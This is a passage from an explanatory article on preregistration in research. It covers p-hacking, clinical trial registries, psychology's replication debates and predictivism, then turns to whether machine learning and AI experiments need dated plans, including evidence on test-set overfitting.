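# Preregistration and pre-stated predictions in machine learning and AI safety experiments

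## What preregistration is and where it came from

Preregistration is the practice of putting a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis on a dated record before anyone knows the results. Researchers do this because someone who has already seen the data can usually find a reasonable-looking analysis that gives the answer they hoped for. Medical researchers made preregistration routine for clinical trials in the 2000s. Psychologists took it up in the following decade, after other teams repeated many published experiments and failed to get the same results. Machine learning researchers came to it late. Some now write full plans, while people working on AI safety have more often informally noted what they expected to find, or asked colleagues to guess a result before releasing it.

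Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, ran an experiment to show how flexible analysis can produce a false result. Twenty undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or "Kalimba", an instrumental. The students then gave their date of birth and their father's age, and the psychologists used the father's age to adjust for differences between the students. After the adjustment, the Beatles listeners were almost a year and a half younger than the others (20.1 years against 21.5), with a p-value of 0.040. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least this extreme if there is no real effect. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as "statistically significant", so the result met the field's ordinary standard for concluding that the song had made people younger.

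That account is true but incomplete. Later in the same article, the three psychologists reported what they had left out. They had tested 34 students, including a third group that heard "Hot Potato" by the Wiggles. They had not decided in advance when to stop, and they had run the analysis after roughly every ten students. They had also asked the students a dozen questions, including the square root of 100, their political orientation and how much they would enjoy eating at a diner. Without the adjustment for father's age, the gap shrank to 0.9 years and the p-value rose to 0.33, so the difference was not statistically significant.

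A reader of the short version could not have discovered this. It contains one comparison, one adjustment and one p-value, and it met the reporting standards of the time. The raw data might not have helped either, because, as Simmons and colleagues point out, a journal that lets authors drop a condition from the article would presumably let them drop it from the data file too. They call the choices involved researcher degrees of freedom, meaning decisions in a study about data, measures, exclusions or tests that could reasonably have been made differently. In a language model experiment, these also include the prompt wording and the choice of model. A specification is one complete combination of these choices.

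### How fast false positives accumulate

A false positive is a significant result where no real effect exists. The 0.05 threshold holds the risk to 5% for a single test. Suppose instead that a researcher runs k independent tests and there is nothing to find in any of them. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly coming up empty, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

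1 − 0.95^k

At a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23% for 5 independent tests and 64% for 20, if there are no real effects. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment "will improve health", measures five health outcomes, and afterwards decides that the one that improved was the relevant one. If the treatment is useless and the outcomes are independent, the researcher still has about a 23% chance of having a success to report.

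Analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the formula somewhat overstates the risk. Simmons and colleagues measured the risk by simulating 15,000 samples of pure noise. A researcher who tested two moderately correlated outcomes and their average got a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14% for three independent tests. The rate rose to 60.7%, about what 18 independent tests would produce, when the researcher could also add ten observations per group if the first result wasn't significant, choose whether to adjust for gender, and drop one of three conditions. Repeated testing alone produced a false positive 22% of the time when the researcher started with 10 observations per group and tested again after adding each new one, up to 50.

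The Bonferroni correction, the standard adjustment for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Judging each of twenty tests at 0.0025 brings the overall risk of a false positive back to just under 5%. But the correction requires an honest count of the tests, and Simmons and colleagues rejected it as a general solution because nobody can say how many degrees of freedom went into a given finding.

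### What a dated plan can stop

P-hacking means trying analyses or settings until one gives the wanted result, then reporting only that one. A sufficiently specific plan can prevent this. The researcher names a primary outcome, the one measure used to judge the main hypothesis, and fixes the test, the exclusions and the sample size, which leaves little else to try. A researcher can still register a bad plan. Nosek and colleagues imagine one that tries a series of exclusion rules and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. The statistics would be just as invalid as with unregistered p-hacking, but anyone who read the plan would see the problem.

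HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known, means presenting a hypothesis that came from the data as if it had come first. Researchers can do this without being dishonest, because people who learn an outcome tend to feel that they would have predicted it (hindsight bias), and researchers can sincerely misremember what their own study was for. A dated hypothesis shows what they predicted before seeing the results, provided it is precise enough for the results to prove it wrong. A prediction like "will improve health" is too vague for that.

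A subtler problem is that researchers who run only one analysis, in good faith, may still let the data influence which analysis they choose. Gelman and Loken (2013) describe this in *The garden of forking paths*. Let y be the data, φ the full set of analysis choices, and T the resulting test. A researcher who fixes the choices beforehand computes T(y; φ). A p-hacker computes the test under many versions of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken believe most researchers compute a single test, T(y; φ(y)), in which the choices depend on the data. If the data had come out differently, they would have run a different test and found it equally natural.

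Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its problems concern health care or the military. If the predicted pattern appeared only among men, the researcher could explain that men are more ideological; if only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher could also keep independents in the sample or exclude them. Each of these choices can be made to fit the original hypothesis, and on any given dataset only one of them looks obvious. A p-value depends on what would have happened with other data, so the tests the researcher *would* have run on those data undermine it even though nobody ran them. "We only did one analysis" is therefore a weak defence. Because one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical tests, stating the hypothesis in advance offers little protection unless a plan also fixes φ, the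 analysis choices.

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. A dated plan does much less to prevent this. Nosek and colleagues describe a laboratory that preregisters every experiment and gets one positive result in 20 tries, the rate expected from chance alone at the 5% significance level. If the laboratory publishes only that result, the paper will mislead readers unless they can learn about the other 19 experiments, even if every plan was sound. Public registries help because outsiders can count the studies that were never published. A stronger remedy is for journals to decide whether to publish a study before its results exist.

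### Confirmatory and exploratory analysis

A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the researcher fixed before seeing the data. An exploratory analysis looks for patterns that suggest new hypotheses. The same calculation can be either, depending on whether the researcher chose it before or after seeing the data. Nosek and colleagues, who prefer the terms prediction and postdiction, say that science needs both and that the harm comes from presenting one as the other. They conclude that a purely exploratory paper should contain no p-values, because it tested no hypothesis.

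Preregistration therefore leaves researchers free to explore, so long as they label exploratory findings as such. Gelman and Loken still had doubts about using it themselves. They wrote that in most of their projects the important hypotheses came from looking at the data, much of which consisted of election results and opinion polls they already knew well. Where new data are easy to collect, they recommend exploring first and then repeating the experiment under a fixed plan. They cite the psychologist Brian Nosek and two co-authors, who did this with a study of perceptual judgment and political attitudes. The first experiment gave a large, significant effect. The three then repeated it with a large new sample, which by their own estimate gave them a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but the p-value was 0.59.

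The early work in such a sequence is often a pilot, a preliminary run that settles the design and whose data are left out of the confirmatory test. Deciding afterwards whether the first batch of data was "just a pilot", and so whether to leave it out, is one more researcher degree of freedom.

Machine learning has long had its own version of this separation in the held-out test set, which researchers keep out of training and tuning so they can measure a model's performance on unseen cases. This guards well against one kind of self-deception, but Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that it does not protect the growing number of studies that treat language models as experimental subjects, because in those studies the experiment is the evaluation and there is nothing to hold out.

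### From drug trials to psychology

In 1966 the psychologist David Bakan suggested a central registry in which researchers would declare, before collecting data, whether they planned a one-tailed or a two-tailed test, a choice that can halve a p-value. Medicine built the first large registries, mainly out of concern about trials that went unreported. A 1997 US law called for a public registry of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened on 29 February 2000 with over 4,000 studies, most of them sponsored by the National Institutes of Health, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *Debut of ClinicalTrials.gov* (2000).

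Registration was largely voluntary until medical journals began to require it. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members included *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its 11 journals would consider a trial only if its investigators had registered it publicly. Trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 had to be registered by the time the first patient enrolled. In ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration*, the editors objected to selective reporting, because doctors change their practice based on many trials taken together and sponsors could hide the trials with unwelcome results.

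De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), in *Update on Trials Registration*, required a short entry of 20 items, including the target sample size and the primary outcome with its time of measurement, such as blood pressure at 12 months. They did not ask for a statistical analysis plan. They also had to ask registrants to fill in the form properly, because some drug companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. Congress widened the legal duty to submit in 2007, and the registry now holds more than half a million entries.

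In psychology, the concern began with how researchers analyzed their data. In 2011 a leading journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show students sensing the future, in one case guessing the position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time. The paper reporting the Beatles experiment, published the same year, called for disclosure rather than registration: researchers should fix a stopping rule beforehand and report every measure, condition and exclusion. For the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), teams repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Significant results were reported in 97% of the originals but found in only 36% of the repeats, and the effects were on average half the size. The Association for Psychological Science's *Report Demonstrates Need for Improved Reproducibility in Psychological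 Science* cautioned that a failed repeat does not prove the original wrong, since it can miss a real effect or differ in some detail that matters. Even so, psychologists found it hard to keep treating p < 0.05 as a guarantee that an effect was real.

The Open Science Framework (OSF), a general research platform run by the nonprofit Center for Open Science, lets researchers in any field deposit a frozen, dated plan. It held about 7,000 registrations in 2017 and, by Vaccaro's count, more than 100,000 public ones by 2026. AsPredicted offers a form with a few questions on topics such as the hypothesis, the key measure, the exact analyses, the exclusions and the sample size. Nosek and colleagues decline to call AsPredicted a registry because researchers can keep a completed form private forever, and so could reveal only the plans that worked out.

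In 2013 the psychologist Chris Chambers introduced registered reports at the journal *Cortex*. By 2024 more than 350 journals had adopted the model, according to Hilda Bastian's *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* on PLOS Blogs. How much all this improved the published record is still contested.

### Plans, registered reports, predictions and forecasts

People use "preregistered" loosely for at least four arrangements, and these bind their authors to very different things.

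Researchers file an ordinary preregistration in a registry without anyone reviewing the plan or any journal promising to publish the results. They commit to running and reporting all the listed analyses and to disclosing every deviation, meaning any difference between the study they registered and the one they carried out. Deviations are common and often innocent. Nosek and colleagues give the example of a researcher who plans to test 100 infants but manages to recruit only 60. Some of the infants then fall asleep, which her plan didn't cover. She can change the plan, provided she discloses the change.

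In a registered report, the researcher sends the question and methods to a journal before running the study, and reviewers can demand changes while the plan is still easy to change. If they are satisfied, the journal gives in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish whatever the result, provided the researcher follows the plan. After the study, reviewers judge only how well the researcher carried it out and kept to the plan. This mutual commitment makes the format effective against publication bias. Machine learning researchers have tried it mainly in workshops at the NeurIPS conference.

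An informal list of predictions commits researchers to much less than a preregistration does. Before the run, they write down what they think will happen, sometimes with a credence (the probability a person assigns to a statement), but they don't specify how they will analyse the data. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, explains why this matters. Readers can use a prediction made in advance to judge whether the data tested a theory or helped to build it, but they need an analysis plan fixed in advance to judge how far to trust the p-value. Researchers can provide either without the other. A researcher with no theory can register a test for a sex difference in some trait and keep the error rate at 5%, while one who correctly predicts the difference but doesn't specify the test in advance has done nothing to control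 that rate. Ledgerwood observes that students often mistakenly think a correct prediction makes a result more robust.

In outside forecasting, people who are not running an experiment predict its result. The organiser describes the study, asks forecasters for probabilities, and commits to a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether a prediction came true. A common way to grade the forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. The experimenters commit only to the measurement named in the criterion and can analyse everything else as they please. The forecasts give them a record of how surprising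 the result was to informed people who had not yet seen it, which hindsight bias makes almost impossible to reconstruct later.

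## What preregistration changed in medicine and psychology

If preregistration stops researchers from choosing their results after the fact, registered studies should report fewer successes than unregistered ones, and published papers should match their registered plans. Medicine and psychology have used registration long enough to test both predictions. Registered studies report fewer successes in some comparisons but not others, and authors depart from their plans most of the time, usually without saying so.

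### Heart trials before and after the registry

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at large randomised trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Each trial had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. One trial in each group found significant harm, and the rest found no significant effect.

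Investigators registered all 25 of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing them, but none of the 30 earlier ones. In the earlier period, investigators who had measured many outcomes could decide afterwards which to emphasize, and seven of the 30 papers never named a primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin found that in 12 of the 25 registered trials, a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome showed a significant benefit. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the main result, about half of the later trials could have passed as successes, close to the 57% success rate of the earlier trials.

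That count is more persuasive than the before-and-after comparison, because so much else changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations for the decline. Investigators used placebos about as often in both periods (60% and 64% of trials), and drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made successful results more likely. They could not rule out others. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving a new treatment less room to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the decline.

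According to their tables, funding for 18 of the 25 registered trials began before the registry opened in 2000, so the investigators cannot have registered those trials at the outset. They registered before publishing, which is a weaker safeguard than registering before the first patient enrolls.

### Outcomes switched after registration

Registration restrains investigators only if someone compares the finished paper with the plan. The physician Ben Goldacre and nine colleagues made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. EASE's *How deep does the misreporting rabbit-hole go?* (2019) reports that all five journals had endorsed CONSORT, the standard guidelines for reporting trials. Most also belonged to the committee of editors that had made registration a condition of publication.

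*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) found that 58 of 67 trials had discrepancies that called for a correction letter. Some authors left out outcomes they had promised to report, and others added new ones without saying so. The team sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them.

The replies help explain why the practice persists. CONSORT allows investigators to change their outcomes after a trial has started, provided they declare the change in the paper. Several correspondents defended the changes but did not address the missing declarations. *COMPare* quotes one reply saying that pre-specification matters but "is not an altar at which to worship", since nobody designs a perfect trial at the outset, though nobody had asked for a perfect trial. *How often are outcomes switched in clinical trials?* (Goldacre, 2016) also mentions a stranger response,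 that the COMPare team had found too much misreporting to be believed.

### Positive results in psychology

Psychologists have run a more direct comparison, because their field publishes registered reports and ordinary papers at the same time. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology as of November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. They looked only at the first hypothesis in each, which the data supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

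The evidence is much weaker for preregistration without the journal's promise to publish. *Olmo van den Akker*, a summary of that researcher's doctoral project by the graduate school IOPS, reports that preregistered and ordinary studies did not differ in their share of positive results. In the comparison, published in 2024, van den Akker and colleagues took 193 psychology studies that had won a preregistration prize or badge, excluding registered reports, and paired each with an unregistered study from the same year that cited similar literature. They had predicted fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors among the preregistered studies, but found none of these differences.

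| Measure | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size (correlation scale) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

The average effect size was lower in the preregistered studies, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.175) and the medians were almost the same, 0.28 and 0.30. The comparison does not support the claim that preregistration yields smaller effects or more null results. The clear differences were in planning. Preregistered studies were more than twice as likely to include a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, and they had larger samples.

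Still, van den Akker's group may have missed a real difference. For preregistered studies, they traced each registered hypothesis to its result in the paper. Ordinary papers had no registered hypotheses, so the group counted nearly every statistical result in the results section, including minor ones whose outcome mattered to nobody. That probably explains why they found 68% positive results in ordinary papers while Scheel and colleagues, who looked only at first hypotheses, found 96%. Earlier teams had found fewer positive results among preregistered studies (in one case 48% against 66%), but their samples included registered reports. Van den Akker's group also departed from its own preregistration by leaving out hypotheses that predicted no effect. It disclosed the change and reported the results with and without those hypotheses, which hardly differed.

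### How often authors depart from their plans

A preregistered study can resemble an ordinary one if its authors do not follow the plan. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) read all 23 articles, with 38 plans between them, that *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They excluded 11 plans, either because it was unclear which document was the final version or because the plan lacked basics such as a sample size or a statistical analysis. For the remaining 27 studies, they compared the plan with the paper on six points, including the hypothesis, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis.

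Two of the 27 studies followed their preregistered plans throughout, and in a third the authors disclosed every change. The other 24 each contained at least one departure that the authors did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the exclusion rules (12 studies).

Many of these departures were harmless. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra child by mistake, and said so. Some authors told Claesen and colleagues that they had changed an analysis because a reviewer asked them to. Others had removed duplicate IP addresses from an online sample and thought the step too routine to mention. Claesen and colleagues stress that they found no proof of p-hacking, and they did not try to judge how much each departure mattered. They also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so an author who committed to little could score better than one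 who wrote everything down.

Researchers in other fields also depart from their plans without disclosing it. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 93 plans in economics and political science, in which 18% of the papers included unregistered tests and 82% of those papers did not disclose them. Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues reviewed 20 preregistered gambling studies in *Preregistration specificity and adherence* and found undisclosed departures in 65% of them, although the plans became more specific and researchers followed them more closely between 2017 and 2020. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared registered hypotheses with published ones in *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* and concluded that selective reporting was common, though less so in replications.

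Registering a study also does not guarantee that it will be published, so publication bias persisted. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* cites an estimate that close to half of the preregistrations on the Open Science Framework never led to a published paper, in some cases because the researchers had found no clear positive result.

### Why the comparisons do not prove cause and effect

Nobody assigned these researchers to preregister or not, so those who preregistered may have been more careful to begin with, more junior, or more worried about their reputation for rigour. Any of these could affect the results they publish. Registered reports attract replications of doubtful findings, and they attract hypotheses that an author privately expects to fail, since the format guarantees publication whatever the result. Badges, data sharing and demands for larger samples arrived in psychology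 at about the same time.

Some arithmetic shows how far selection could account for the gap that Scheel and colleagues found. Let π be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let w be the statistical power, the chance that a study detects a true effect. If researchers report every test honestly at the 5% threshold, the expected share of positive results is

πw + 0.05(1 − π)

To reach 96%, both π and w would have to be at least 0.96. Psychologists' hypotheses would almost always have to be true, and their studies would almost never miss an effect. As Choi recounts, Scheel and colleagues made this argument with a threshold of 90% for both quantities, and research on actual sample sizes contradicts even that lower threshold. So p-hacking, publication bias or both must be filtering the ordinary literature.

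The formula is less helpful with the 44%. If about 46% of the hypotheses in a literature were true, studies with 90% power would produce that figure without any bias. Researchers may test hypotheses of the same quality in ordinary papers, with the failures filtered out, or they may keep their safer hypotheses for ordinary papers and send the risky ones to registered reports. Both probably happen, but nobody knows in what proportion.

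*Scientific reform*, a post on the blog of a research group in Eindhoven, describes an experiment that could in principle settle whether preregistration improves science. It would randomly assign scientists to work without preregistration, to preregister everything, or to publish only registered reports, then compare which group's theories last. Nobody will run this experiment, and the blogger doubts that conclusive evidence for any such reform will ever exist.

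### A retracted paper on the benefits of rigour

One large project seemed to come close. *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) described how four laboratories found 16 new effects and then repeated one another's experiments. The laboratories used large samples, preregistration and open methods throughout, and 86% of the repeats succeeded. The paper's 17 authors included Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, one of the three psychologists behind the Beatles experiment. The authors wrote that the result justified confidence in such methods, and several promoted it widely.

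In a draft quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that the design could not support the claim. All four laboratories had followed the same practices, so there was no comparison group. After going through the project's public files, the two critics pointed out in the version the journal published, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, that the researchers had originally set out to test whether merely investigating a phenomenon makes the effect shrink, not to study replicability. The researchers had also not preregistered the analyses behind their main claim, although their article stated that they had.

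*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. The notice cited faults that preregistration is meant to prevent, including misstatement of the study's hypotheses, missing preregistration for the main analyses, outcomes chosen with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, looked for the preregistrations that the paper claimed for its pilot studies and found only a handful (Hullman 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*). The paper sometimes used "original discoveries" to mean the pilots and sometimes the later confirmatory studies, which made the replication rate hard to interpret. Two of the paper's original reviewers had already complained about the missing information on the pilots.

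In a comment under Hullman's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman observed that a great many published papers share these faults and are never retracted. Hullman agreed that this paper had drawn unusual scrutiny but thought the scrutiny was warranted.

The episode is embarrassing for reformers, but it is weak evidence about whether preregistration works, because a project without a comparison group could not have answered that question even with a perfect plan. It is better evidence of how readers treat the word "preregistered". The claim passed peer review at a prominent journal and was discredited when outsiders opened the files, which they could do only because the authors had put them in a public repository.

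### Severe tests and weak theories

In Choi's account, Daniel Lakens, a co-author of the registered reports comparison, bases the case for preregistration on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severity rather than on counts of positive results. A claim has passed a severe test if the test would very probably have exposed the claim as false, had it been false. A hypothesis that a researcher builds from the data will fit those data whether or not it is true, so the fit does not test it. A finished article can look the same whether the hypothesis came before or after the data, but a dated plan lets other people judge how severe the test was.

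On this view, preregistration lets readers see how severe a test was but doesn't make it more severe. A departure from the plan can therefore improve the analysis and still make the test less severe. Suppose a registered test comes out non-significant, the researcher notices some extreme values that the plan didn't mention, and removing them makes the result significant. The second analysis may well be better, but it gave the researcher another chance to find a significant result, so readers should trust it less than if the plan had called for it.

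Critics doubt that preregistration addresses what they see as psychology's main problem, weak theory. In 2020 Aba Szollosi, Danielle Navarro and five co-authors argued that the link between a statistical model and the theory behind it limits how informative a statistical test can be. If the link is loose, neither a correct nor a failed prediction is much evidence about the theory, because the theory didn't require that prediction. A strong theory determines which comparisons to make, so researchers have little left to fix in advance. They saw no reason to think that preregistration would improve theories.

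Defenders reply that they promised only honest tests of existing theories, not better theories. They also ask for an example of a psychological theory strong enough to dictate the exclusion rules, the data cleaning and the statistical model, and the critics have not offered one. This seems a fair reply to the claim that strong theories make preregistered plans unnecessary. It does not answer the critics' other point, that a field could register every study, report every result faithfully, and still learn very little if its hypotheses were not based on any theory.

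Devezer, who later helped get the Protzko paper retracted, raised a different objection in 2021 with Navarro and two others. They argued that reformers recommend solutions without the formal work that statisticians would demand of a new method. They criticized, for example, the rule against using the same data twice. Statisticians often do this legitimately, as in trials that check the results partway through and adjust the significance threshold to compensate. The validity of an inference depends on correctly accounting for the procedure, and preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

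*The torture of straw men*, a reply on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, argues that Devezer and colleagues attack claims that reformers do not make. It also argues that the distinction between predicting a result and dredging through data for one has a sound basis in both frequentist and Bayesian statistics. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because a correct account of the procedure has to include the analyses that the researcher would have run on other data, and it is hard to see where a reader would get that account without a plan.

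### Does a prediction count for more than an explanation?

Philosophers of science argued about a broader form of this question long before psychologists began using registries. Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. Choi argues that predictivism gives a reason to preregister that does not depend on the disputed evidence about results.

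A fact can support a theory even if it was known before the theory was proposed. Well before Einstein published general relativity, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, yet physicists count the drift as strong support for Einstein's theory. Most philosophers therefore ask whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory, not just which came first. The philosopher Alan Musgrave pointed out an odd consequence of this test. Two scientists might arrive at the same theory, one by fitting data sets P and Q and the other by fitting P alone. Q would then support the theory only for the second scientist.

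Patrick Maher argues that successful predictions are evidence that the person making them has a reliable method. In his example, someone flips a coin 99 times and gets an irregular sequence. Peter predicted every flip in advance, while Adel wrote down the results as they happened. Both now predict that the next flip will be heads. The chance of Peter calling all 99 flips by luck is 1 in 2^99, or about 1 in 6 × 10^29. Even a sceptic who initially gave Peter a one-in-a-billion chance of having a reliable method should now be almost certain that he has one, and should expect heads. Adel's list would be correct whether or not Adel could predict flips, so Adel's prediction alone leaves the chance of heads at one half.

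Maher's argument works only if Peter's failed predictions are also publicly recorded. If a thousand people guessed privately and only those who guessed correctly published, we would learn nothing about anyone's method. This is a reason for public registries, and it concerns publication bias more than p-hacking.

Marc Lange changed the example so that the coin alternates between heads and tails on every flip. Adel's forecast now looks as good as Peter's, even though Adel predicted nothing, because the pattern is convincing. Lange concluded that after-the-fact explanations are weaker because they tend to string together unrelated facts. Choi adds a case in which an author reports 20 perfectly alternating flips but had preregistered 35. The author may have picked the 20 out of a sequence with no pattern.

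John Worrall asks whether the theorist needed the data to determine some part of the theory, regardless of what the theorist was thinking at the time. The Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse held that God had created the Earth recently, complete with fossils that looked ancient. The fossils fit that account perfectly but give nobody else a reason to believe it, because Gosse wrote them into it. John Couch Adams explained the irregular motion of Uranus by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it. That fit also gave little support to Newton's theory until an astronomer found Neptune with a telescope.

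In physics, anyone can inspect a theory and see whether it could have been adjusted to fit the results, so Einstein did not need to preregister his predictions. Choi argues that younger sciences rarely allow this. If a hypothesis about party loyalty and mathematics scores could fit an effect in men, in women or in everyone, readers cannot tell from the hypothesis alone whether the reported version came from theory or from the data. The weaker the theory, the more readers need a record of what the researchers committed to before they saw the data.

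## Deciding whether a machine learning experiment should be preregistered

Machine learning researchers often find that a technique works long before anyone can explain why. If Choi is right that readers need a dated record most where theory is weakest, the field should be a good candidate for preregistration, but few of its researchers have used it. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) found only four papers that mentioned preregistration in the main archive of natural language processing (NLP) research.

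In *The Case Against Registered Reports*, Gundersen (2021) checked the top 20 AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none accepted registered reports. Despite the paper's title, Gundersen rejected each of the likely reasons for this lack of interest. One was that AI research is mostly theoretical, but an earlier survey by Gundersen and a colleague had classed 81% of papers at the top conferences as experimental.

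Other researchers have raised stronger objections. Most of these are right about some kinds of experiment and wrong about others.

### What a held-out test set protects

Researchers who see no need for preregistration can point to the held-out test set. A model's score on unseen examples estimates how well it will do on all data of that kind. With 10,000 examples, chance alone will rarely move the score by more than about one percentage point either way. Researchers can even score many models on the same test set, provided they finish designing all of them before they see any scores. For t models and N examples, a standard bound guarantees with 95% probability that every score falls within

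√(ln(40t) / 2N)

of the model's true accuracy. For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, that is 2.3 percentage points.

The guarantee fails once researchers look at each score before designing the next model, which is how most people work. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) draws this contrast, and *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives a worst case in which someone submits random guesses to a test of N yes-or-no questions, keeps the sets that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. After i submissions, the vote can beat chance on that test by an amount proportional to √(i/N), but it will do no better than chance on new questions. With the same numbers as before, √(i/N) is 0.32, so the false gain could be far larger than 2.3 points.

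For some years researchers thought this was happening. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited machine learning competitions run by the company Kaggle, where entries often did worse on fresh data than on the test set behind the public leaderboard. Two studies published in 2019 suggested that the problem was much smaller.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images whose original test sets had been in use for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The newest models lost the least. If overuse of the old test sets had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their designers had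 the longest history of tuning to build on. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. It compared the public ranking, which contestants could consult throughout, with the final ranking on a test set that the organisers used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recalls being "deeply surprised" by this work.

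In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the rule against tuning on the test set to measure the effect. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) chosen before training. They compared the model that did best on separate validation data with the one that did best on the test set. On CIFAR-10, both methods gave the same test score in 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same model. Across three of the benchmarks, the average gain from tuning on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 20 of 24 cases, and the ranking of models barely changed.

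Fregonara and colleagues also report that the gain was statistically significant on every benchmark, but this means little because a model chosen for its test score cannot score lower on that test than another model from the same pool. The informative result is that the gain was small. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) is similarly reassuring about a related problem, in which further tuning on validation data leads to a worse choice of settings. It found no such effect in about 60% of tuning runs.

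Benchmarks probably hold up this well because someone else has already fixed the examples, the correct answers and the measure of success. That leaves fewer choices to exploit, though some remain. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) describes HARKing on a benchmark, where a team tries several ideas, publishes the one that scored best, and writes as if it had expected that one to win. The team can also choose the dataset or the metric after seeing the results. Fregonara and colleagues point out that a comparison favours a team that tunes on the test set if its rivals tune on validation data. A test set gives a good estimate of a model's accuracy but weaker support for the claim that a new method is better than the old ones.

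A behavioural experiment on a language model has even less protection. Suppose researchers want to know whether models flatter their users. They write the prompts, decide which replies count as flattery, and choose the models. If they set aside half the replies as a "test set", the two halves will agree because they came from the same prompts. This shows that the result is stable for those prompts, but not whether other reasonable prompts would have produced it. Setting aside some of the prompts instead would work only if the researchers first settled which range of prompts the claim covers and which replies count, and those decisions make up most of a preregistration.

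Vaccaro compares fields by the cost of another run and the number of defensible ways to conduct the experiment. Experiments on people leave many choices to the researcher, but each run is expensive. Benchmark runs are cheap, but the benchmark fixes most of the choices. Experiments on AI agents are cheap and leave nearly every choice to the researcher.

### When a run costs a dollar

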